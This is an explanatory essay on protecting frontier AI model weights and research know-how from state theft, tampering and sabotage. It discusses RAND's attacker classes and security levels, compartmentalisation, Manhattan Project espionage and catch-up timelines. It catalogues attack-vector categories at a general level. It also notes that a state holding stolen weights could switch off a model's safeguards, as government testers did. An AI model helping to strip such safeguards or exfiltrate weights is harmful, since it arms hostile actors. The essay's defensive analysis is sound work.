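# Protecting advanced AI systems from theft and hacking by states when research secrecy fails

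## What is being protected, and what would it mean for secrecy to fail?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These general-purpose systems can write software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks on a computer. They are expensive to make, but copying one costs very little. A foreign government that wants such a system can build one, buy access to one or try to steal one, and a government that fears a rival's system may try to damage it. Developers rely partly on secrecy about their methods to stay ahead. If that secrecy fails, they still have the trained model, the computers that run it, and any assurance that nobody has interfered with either.

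### The trained model and the chips that run it

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Engineers choose its architecture, which fixes how its parts connect. Its weights, billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. Training starts with weights that are close to random. A computer feeds text through the function, compares the predicted next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, and further rounds of training then shape the model's behaviour. The finished weights are a list of numbers on the developer's disk. An exact copy of that list, run on suitable machines, behaves as the original does.

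Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an idea of how large a model's weights are. Moonshot released it as an open-weight model on 27 July 2026, putting the weights online for developers to download, adapt and run (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). It was close to the frontier at the time. By Moonshot's own account, it performed slightly worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two American models whose developers keep the weights to themselves (吕, 2026, *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to a user's deployment report on Hugging Face, the website through which Moonshot distributes the model. That is about four and a half bits per weight, and the model would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive.

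Running the model takes more hardware than storing it. To produce tokens at a useful speed, a machine needs the weights in the fast memory attached to its processors. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in that memory. The Hugging Face user ran the model on NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Eleven of these cannot quite hold the file, and the computation itself also needs memory, so the user spread the model over sixteen. Newer hardware requires fewer chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest set-up.

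A single running copy of the model has limited capacity, however. In the user's test, the sixteen chips produced about 147 tokens a second, shared among 54 simultaneous requests, or fewer than three tokens a second for each. At that rate, a million simultaneous requests would occupy roughly 300,000 H200s. That overestimates the number of chips needed, because throughput was still rising when the test stopped and newer chips are substantially faster. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for production use, according to the hosting company Northflank. A thief with two servers could supply a research team or an intelligence unit, but using the model across a whole economy would take more chips than most states can obtain.

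Computing power, or compute, is therefore an asset in its own right. A rival cannot copy chips over a network as it could the file, so it has to buy them, seize them or gain the use of someone else's. It can also try to disable the developer's chips.

Running a model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of 2023, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate more than fifteen trillion tokens for the price of the training. Besides the weights, the thief would need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture.

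### Three kinds of secret

A developer may want to hide that a project exists, how far along it is, and how its systems are built. It will also want sole possession of the weights and of the passwords and cryptographic keys that give access to them. These secrets are kept in different places, and a rival can learn one without learning the others.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the earlier RAND study, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. They include architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for refining a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model run faster. Some can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while others take up tens of thousands of lines of code. Because insights exist in documents,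 software and people's heads, they are much harder to confine than a file.

Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in value. Weights give a thief a working model at once, with no further research, while an insight gives the thief a way to make better models, provided they have the compute, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that had obtained the method before its publication would have gained no usable model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

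Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that average rate, a rival whose methods are *m* months out of date needs 2^(*m*/8) times the leader's compute to get the same result, or about 2.8 times after one year and eight times after two. A leak of everything the leader had learned in those two years would cut the compute the rival needs by seven-eighths. Real leaks are narrower, and a single technique would yield only part of that saving.

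Research secrecy has failed when a rival knows that the project exists, roughly how far it has got and how the system works, but only the developer has the weights and keys. Such failure is a matter of degree. A rival might know that a technique exists, understand it in outline, hold the working code, or employ the people who wrote it. Even releasing a product reveals something, because outsiders can infer parts of a model's architecture from its published test results, outputs and response times, although a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Time matters as well, since some insights give an advantage for only weeks before others find them independently. A sensible measure of the failure is the change in lead time, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present level by its own work.

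Securing the weights does not fully protect a model's abilities either, because a rival can copy some of them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone who steals the weights can also learn some of the methods behind them, possibly including the architecture, whereas learning the methods does not reveal the weights. But a weight thief also needs methods and compute, so a large state that learns the methods has both, since it already has the compute.

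### Kerckhoffs's principle and where it breaks down

Cryptographers have long assumed that the design of a system will not stay secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) presents the second as a requirement that a cipher system not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, a short secret value that the users choose and can change, should need to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Cryptographers assume this because enemies do obtain cipher systems, through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering, as the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains.

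The same textbook contrasts encryption with steganography, the practice of hiding that a message exists at all. Steganography gives no protection once the enemy finds the message, whereas encryption is designed for messages the enemy is expected to read. A developer that hides a project's existence is relying on a form of steganography, and one that relies on rivals not knowing its methods is like someone who relies on keeping a cipher's design secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should defend the model as if rivals already knew both secrets. System security, unlike research secrecy, means keeping rivals from copying, altering or disabling the system even when they know how it was built. A developer can still keep its methods secret under this principle, as long as the safety of the weights does not depend on it.

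In this comparison, the weights are the key, and they make a very poor one. Kerckhoffs wanted keys that people could remember without notes and change at will, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. Their size helps the defender somewhat because, as RAND points out, a large transfer is easier to notice and block. However, customers expect answers at any hour, so the weights sit in the memory of many machines that take requests from the internet. RAND treats this demand for constant availability as a serious constraint on how far a developer can isolate the weights.

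The worst difficulty is replacing what was stolen. If a key is stolen, its owner can pick a new one, and the old key won't open anything locked with the new one. A developer whose model is stolen can train another at great expense, but the stolen copy still works exactly as before and loses value only as better models overtake it. Petitcolas draws a general lesson from Kerckhoffs that secrets should be few and easy to replace. A developer can follow this for the passwords and encryption keys that protect the weights, but not for the weights themselves.

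The comparison with cryptography also fails in a less obvious way. Knowing how a developer trains its models helps a rival produce its own weights, which may be just as good, whereas an enemy who learns how a good cipher works should be no closer to finding the key. When AI research leaks, the developer therefore loses lead time that system security cannot restore. Kerckhoffs's principle is a sound rule for building defences around a model, but it does not imply that leaked research is harmless.

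### Theft, tampering and sabotage

Security engineers divide their task into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI system these correspond to protection against theft, tampering and sabotage.

A breach of confidentiality gives the thief a working model, though the owner still has one too. A breach of integrity means someone has altered the system, for example by corrupting its training data so that it misbehaves in certain circumstances, and the owner may go on trusting it. A breach of availability means the owner cannot use the system when needed, perhaps because an attacker has erased the weights or cut the power to the data centre. For the chips, loss of availability is the most important danger. A state that depended on AI for its defence might well fear tampering or sabotage more than theft.

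Protecting against one threat can weaken protection against another. Keeping spare copies of the weights in several places helps protect against sabotage, but it also creates more opportunities for theft. Conversely, the strictest level of protection that RAND describes puts security well ahead of availability, and even forbids engineers to connect an outside device to an isolated network to fix an urgent fault.

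Both RAND studies concentrate on confidentiality. RAND acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but leaves them out of scope, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss them only where they relate to leaks. The studies' scales are widely used in the field, but a developer's place on them is much more informative about theft than about threats to integrity or availability.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of protection

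RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that should withstand attacks of that class. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Plain example | Matching level, with one measure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
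| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same attack on thousands of companies | SL1: a second proof of identity at login |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker who probes a company and moves on if nothing gives way | SL2: weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | A disgruntled researcher with legitimate access | SL3: access to the weights only through software that hinders copying |
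| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4: hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with techniques years ahead of public knowledge | One of the few operations that a leading state puts before all others | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network, except for models in production use |

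The classes describe kinds of operation, and one country can carry out several kinds. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they want most. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how badly some state wants its model, which the developer may not know. RAND groups criminal gangs and insiders together in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

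An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading cyber powers. SL5 carries the weaker claim that one could plausibly say the system would thwart most top-priority operations. Neither level guarantees security, and the chance of a breach grows with repeated attempts. If a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

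For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker. Each level builds on the corresponding level for weights and adds measures for the people, conversations and documents that could leak know-how. A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales. In their example, an organisation pursues SL4 for its weights but keeps to ISL2 for its insights because it judges the weights to be the more likely target. It would be protecting its model from foreign intelligence agencies while accepting that those agencies could probably learn how the model was made.

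## Can research secrets be kept from a determined state?

A developer that wants more protection for its methods than ISL2 offers must restrict how its researchers talk, travel and eventually live, and even those restrictions might fail. During the Second World War, the United States took extreme measures to hide how it was building the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design.

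### Why good ideas are hard to guard

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight's exposure depends on its size, how many people need it, what forms it exists in and how much outsiders can observe. Small ideas are harder to protect than large ones because one person can memorise them. Engineers, technicians and managers may all have to know a technique before the company can use it, and any of them could leak it. Securing the code of a training recipe does not help if a rival can get the recipe from a document or from someone who worked on it. The finished product reveals some ideas, such as the concept of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

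Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Participants in their workshop pointed out that its central idea is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An idea simple enough to explain quickly is often general enough to improve every model a company trains. Knowing what does not work is also valuable, because it spares a rival the failed experiments, and this knowledge takes even less time to pass on.

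### What the experts thought attackers could do

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their July 2026 study mainly on a two-day workshop held in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in writing. They used worksheets to judge which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well each defence would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for documented cases. They converted the experts' yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences, and adjusted any of the five insight security levels that looked too weak or too strong.

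The panel included four security engineers, four security leaders, three hardware specialists and three specialists in human intelligence (spying that works through people), but the list of participants shows only one AI researcher. The panel's opinion of how attackers operate therefore deserves more weight than its opinion of how the defences would affect research. Its scores do not measure how often attacks succeed, because the experts judged only whether an attacker could feasibly attempt them.

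The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, or individual techniques that an attacker might combine, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- abusing existing credentials
- undermining access controls
- bypassing access controls altogether
- exploiting AI systems and the software around them
- human intelligence
- less direct access to data or networks, including surveillance
- physical intrusion
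- attacks through suppliers

Thirty-eight of the 44 attack vectors come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The other six are there mainly because people can talk about an insight, and others can overhear them or see their screens.

The experts rated several attack vectors as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs (OC1). These vectors depend on lapses by the defender, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless handling of departing employees. Human intelligence worried them most, including bribery, recruitment and employees who unintentionally reveal secrets in conversation or at conferences. An amateur might benefit from such a lapse by luck, but a state can use trained recruiters to search for lapses systematically for years. Developers' own AI tools can also expose secrets, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show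 an employee material from a project that the employee has no permission to see.

### What each level of protection costs

The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their own work requires. In their example, the training team at an imaginary company, FrontierOrg, has found a recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr Chen, who works on a different team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

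At ISL1, FrontierOrg has ordinary good security, with encrypted communications and two-factor login. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe. Anyone who stole any employee's login could do the same.

At ISL2, only the training team can open those files. Chen asks her manager, who asks the team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. The arrangement relies on managers' discretion, and its main drawback is a short delay. The other measures at this level, such as security training and proper exit procedures, are also cheap.

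At ISL3, the teams become formal compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements. A member of the training team sends Chen a summary that omits the techniques, using a channel that logs every transfer. The system also raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. The company bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research, screens new recruits and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect people to notice these constraints, but point out that defence contractors already work under similar ones.

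At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every server on Chen's side still could not read the training team's files. Chen now needs approval for foreign travel, reports relationships that might expose her to pressure, submits publications for review and works remotely only from approved, fixed locations. Guards may search her bag when she leaves a secure area. She cannot use AI coding assistants hosted by outside vendors, although a frontier developer could run its own.

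At ISL5, Chen does not know who works on the training team. She sends her question to administrators who are cleared to route it but not to see technical content. Two researchers write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a designated place. Chen works only inside a shielded building. Everyone with access to the most sensitive insights holds a clearance from the same country, which would exclude many foreign researchers. The company restricts travel further and may require staff to live on or beside the site. Construction and clearances can take years, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures may be impossible without a government's help.

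Compartments mainly limit how much a single breach reveals, so even a well-run system is much better at preventing the loss of every secret than at preventing any loss. Suppose a company divides its methods among five compartments, and a state has a 30% chance of getting into each one, independently of the others. Its chance of getting into all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, but its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Real breaches are not independent, since a senior manager may know the contents of several compartments, so the 0.2% estimate is too low.

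### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed on the basic measures of ISL1 and ISL2, on the need to compartmentalize information, and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical protection. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against a state.

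Measures that would slow research or change a company's culture were even more controversial. People who wanted strong security and people who stressed its drawbacks mostly accepted that the threat was real and the drawbacks were serious, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified them. That depends on how much a given insight is worth, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not estimate.

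Lead time is a rough measure of both the harm and the benefit of strict compartments. They hurt AI research in particular, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. If they slowed a developer's progress by a quarter, the developer would lose three months of its lead every year. The restrictions would be worthwhile only if they prevented leaks that would have shortened the lead by more than that. They might be worthwhile for a method that could stay exclusive for years, but almost certainly not for an insight that rivals will find for themselves within weeks.

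Independent discovery also limits what even perfect security can achieve. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to leading American models on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to new algorithms, and they count distillation as one. The saving was probably smaller than the press suggested. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

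### How much Soviet spies learned, and what it was worth

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 500,000 people, according to the historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*. Its managers compartmentalised the work to try to stop even their own scientists from seeing the whole project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based largely on the work of historians, puts the share of employees who spied for the Soviet Union at less than 0.1%. Yet these spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, and Moscow received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources. Most of the spies were motivated by ideology rather than money. A disproportionate number were senior, which probably made compartmentalisation less effective.

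The Manhattan Project's security had other weaknesses that a modern developer might avoid. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies but were hostile to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also worried that Congress would discover its huge budget and cut off the money. In a 2021 history that the essay cites, Wellerstein concludes that the project hid itself successfully from the Axis powers and from American politicians and the public, but failed to keep out the Soviet Union, then an ally. The effort to avoid Congress may have taken attention away from catching Soviet agents.

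The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that spying saved two or three years. He also stresses that Soviet scientists could use the stolen material only because they were already very good. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts that they saved any time, because they checked and rechecked everything they received, partly for fear of American disinformation. He accepts, however, that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

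*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This argument is persuasive, although Holloway's dates are an expert's guess rather than a calculation. Saving even two years may have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but supported one in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

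The Soviets still had to produce the material for a bomb, which had taken up most of the American effort, but stolen knowledge helped them get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's supply, and the ore left to the Soviets was poorly suited to a uranium bomb. It was adequate for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed them how to use plutonium in a bomb. Governments that restrict a rival's access to advanced chips face a similar problem, since leaked methods could let the rival do more with the chips it has.

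AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that both help and hinder spies. A rival can often test a stolen training technique cheaply on a small model, so the laborious checking that Gordin describes should be less of a burden. But researchers also rely on a feel for which directions will succeed, which spies cannot easily copy. If progress comes mainly from building larger models with familiar techniques, there may also be few compact secrets as valuable as the plutonium design. No foreign government today inspires scientists around the world to pass on secrets as Soviet communism did, but nationalism remains a strong motive, and the penalties for stealing from a private company are lighter than those for wartime espionage.

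### Publishing the outline to protect the details

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States government published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. President Truman personally approved its release. Wellerstein traces the report to two motives. The scientists who proposed it thought citizens needed basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted a clear line between what was in the report, which project workers could discuss, and everything else, which remained secret under the Espionage Act. Without that line, he feared, the secret would come out through many small leaks. Some officials also expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway.

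Smyth could include only information that was already known, fairly obvious or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". As a result, his book covered a lot of basic physics but little of the chemistry and engineering that had made the bombs possible.

The Smyth Report still helped the Soviets. According to Gordin, they used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into their programme. Groves had thought of secrets as technical details, while critics of the report's release argued that a rival would save the most time by knowing which general approaches worked. Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong", though neither side knew that spies had already supplied many of the details the report left out.

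AI developers who publish selectively face the same choice. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) argues for mixing openness with secrecy, and holds that research papers are less dangerous to share than code because outsiders find it hard to reconstruct the code from a paper. That is true, but Groves reasoned in much the same way. A well-funded rival can learn from a paper that an approach works, and may need little more.

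### Whether secrecy is worth wanting

Some of the arguments for openness apply even if secrecy works. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. This spreads useful techniques cheaply. It also helps with recruitment, because researchers want to publish and build a reputation. Openness lets outsiders check a developer's safety work, where self-deception is a particular danger. Developers soon notice when a model performs badly, but they can go on believing that a dangerous model is safe. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI.

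Bostrom's main objection is that openness would produce a closer race just when AI becomes most dangerous. A developer might finish a very capable system and need six more months to make it safe. It can wait if its rivals are far behind, but if they all have the same algorithms, a less careful one may take the lead in the meantime. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will not wait. Developers would face the same pressure if a safe design ran more slowly than an unsafe one.

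A simple model by Bostrom shows why isolation favours large projects. Building the system takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers working in isolation for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and all *k* ideas with probability *q*^*k*. Bostrom admits that the model is too simple to be realistic, but it also shows how much a partial leak could matter. If *q* is one half and *k* is five, an isolated group succeeds about 3% of the time. If it steals three of the ideas, it has two left to find, and its chance rises to 25%.

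Bostrom considers a compromise in which developers publish freely at first and stop when the danger grows. But rivals have no reason to trust a promise of sharing that the developer can withdraw. In the 2017 version of the paper, Bostrom favours partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. By these standards, theft is worse than either policy because it makes the race closer without giving outsiders a chance to check the system, and the discovery of spying makes cooperation harder.

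Secrecy also damages the organisation that relies on it, according to *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989). Outside experts cannot point out a secret project's mistakes, and insiders who disagree cannot appeal to them. The more powerful side then tends to win technical disputes, and errors that suit powerful people survive. Secrecy also hides waste and self-serving decisions. Kantrowitz thought this damage built up slowly, so a country could gain from secrecy in a short emergency, while its scientists still had the habits of open research, but lose from it over decades.

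The essay offers little evidence for the decline it predicts. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have worked in secret for generations without obviously collapsing, and companies routinely develop products in secret. Groves's fear of Congress does fit the argument, since it shows secrecy protecting a project's managers from scrutiny at home. Wellerstein warns that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", so a developer that adopts strict secrecy for a crisis should expect to keep it afterwards.

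### How much secrecy to expect

The likely outcome depends on the attacker and the period. The judgements below are for a state that ranks a frontier developer among its top intelligence targets for two or three years. They are rough because none of these sources gives odds for that case.

Full secrecy, in which the state learns nothing important, has perhaps a one-in-twenty chance. It would require that no compartment leaks, every employee stays loyal and discreet, and no rival finds the same ideas independently. Complete failure, in which the state obtains nearly everything in usable detail soon after the developer discovers it, might have a one-in-five chance at a company with ISL1 or ISL2. Stronger compartments would lower that chance considerably. Partial secrecy has the remaining three-in-four chance. The state would know roughly how far the developer had got and pick up many of its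 compact ideas within months, but it would lack much of the code and practical experience.

Partial secrecy is still worth having. If leaks cut a rival's lag in methods from twelve months to six, the compute it needs to match the leader falls from about 2.8 times the leader's to about 1.7 times. A private competitor might struggle to get that much compute, but a large state may well be able to pay for it.

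## Why might guarding the system itself become central to state strategy?

A government that expects rivals to learn most of a developer's methods has to decide how much to spend on protecting the rest. The argument for putting the trained model near the top of its priorities has five steps:

1. Know-how spreads, so the leader cannot keep its advantage through secret methods alone.
2. What still separates the leader from a rival is computing power and the trained model.
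3. Copying the model costs far less than training it.
4. The model matters to military, intelligence or economic power.
5. A capable state will therefore try to take the model or disable it, and the leader's government will have to guard it.

All five are at least partly true at the end of 2026. The strength of the conclusion depends on how long the rival would otherwise wait for an equally good model and what it could do with a stolen copy in the meantime.

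### How well the steps hold

Know-how has spread widely, but at least one leading developer believes it still knows things its rivals don't. Anthropic let outside evaluators study its research in 2026 and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

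Some know-how is also hard to pass on. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that better data explains much of the progress usually credited to better algorithms. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. A spy can describe the filtering in a sentence, but a rival would have to copy or rebuild the large collection of filtered text. Data, like compute and the model itself, therefore still separates the leader from its rivals.

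Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan attributes Chinese developers' compute shortage to American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less access to capital.

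A determined government could narrow that gap for a single project by pooling the country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 NVIDIA H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Pooling China's chips would be slow and disruptive, because they are of many types and belong to many owners who already use them. Still, the national shares probably overstate how far behind a crash programme would start.

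The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of copying it has grown. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and three years at that rate would bring the figure to about $3.3 billion. RAND's upper budget for a standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency is $10 million, or 0.3% of that. Even a top-priority operation at $1 billion would cost less than a third of the training cost. These budgets measure an attacker's effort, and an operation may still fail. A developer's full costs also go well beyond one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

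Tests of hacking ability show most clearly how much the model matters to state power. In July 2026, two government institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks based on known flaws in browser software, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of compromise in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run target would be harder to attack.

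The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot do that, but a state that held the weights could, which would give it an ability it could not buy.

The economic motive for theft is weaker, because serving millions of customers takes many chips and a state that openly sold a stolen model would risk revealing the theft. There is still a lot of revenue to gain, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

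Many people in the field already expect states to target advanced AI systems. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects in AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first in importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from more spending on AI security. A state with too few chips to benefit from a stolen copy might still want to disable the original.

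### How long a rival would otherwise wait

Effective compute is a developer's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A developer that doubles its chips and halves the computation its methods need has four times as much effective compute. If a rival needs *G* times its current effective compute to match the leader's present model, and its effective compute grows *r*-fold each year, it has to wait 12 × ln *G* / ln *r* months.

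Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, and its methods need three times as much computation for the same result. It would need 30 times as much effective compute to match the leader's current level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite yearly growth of about threefold from algorithms and fivefold from training compute, or fifteenfold combined. At that rate, the rival would reach that level in about 15 months.

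If the leader's methods leak, the factor of three disappears and the wait falls to about 10 months. A copy of the weights eliminates the wait entirely, but only for that model.

A thief gains less from the weights once research secrecy has failed. In the illustration, the weights save 15 months when the methods are secret and only 10 when they are not. Guarding the weights still becomes a larger part of the leader's strategy, because the leader has less else to guard. This version of the argument requires a large compute gap. If the rival had half of the leader's compute instead of a tenth, it would wait only about three months after a leak, and with equal compute it would need only the time to train its own model.

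The growth rates are uncertain, especially for algorithms. The threefold figure comes from language models released up to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports about the same rate, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. Ho found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Researchers have little public data on how much compute companies use, and some of their statistical methods rely on the false assumption that all developers have equally good software. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

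Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed and gets about 1.6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute followers need to reach an already established level of capability falls. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, so the table below keeps that figure and changes only the gain from methods.

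| Source of the estimate for methods | Yearly gain from methods | Combined with fivefold compute | Wait if methods stay secret | Wait if methods leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 8× | 20 months | 13 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 3× | 15× | 15 months | 10 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 50× | 10 months | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 300× | 7 months | 5 months |

The higher estimates are more relevant to a rival trying to reach a level the leader has already reached, because a follower can use better data and train on other models' outputs. But fivefold growth in compute may be too generous. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and a state under export controls may not manage even that. If the rival's compute grew 2.5-fold and its methods improved tenfold each year, it would wait about 13 months if the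 methods stayed secret and 9 if they leaked.

Actual lags have been at the shorter end. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a seven-month lag means a tenfold gap, not much more than the sevenfold difference in the two countries' chip supply. If it grows fifteenfold, the gap is only fivefold. The similarity between the tenfold gap and the difference in chip supply may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if Chinese developers already knew most of the important methods and mainly lacked chips.

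### Stolen weights and stolen know-how compared

Stolen model weights lose value quickly. According to *The Price of Progress*, the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of test has fallen five- to tenfold a year. A thief could therefore expect anyone to be able to buy the same performance within a year for a fifth to a tenth of the original price.

If a rival's own models are ten months behind the leader's, stealing the leader's latest model closes the gap immediately. Five months later, the stolen model is five months behind the leader's newest but still five months ahead of the rival's own. After ten months, the rival's own models have caught up with the stolen one, and the theft has no further direct value. A state that repeats the theft every five months never falls more than five months behind and never has to pay for a frontier training run. Defenders therefore have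 good reason to worry about an intruder who stays undetected, even if a single stolen model would soon be obsolete.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model because know-how lasts longer. A thief who can't use an insight could still sell it or pass it to someone who can. Stolen know-how lets a rival with as much compute as the leader catch up and stay level. In the illustration, where the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, stolen know-how saves 5 of the 15 months.

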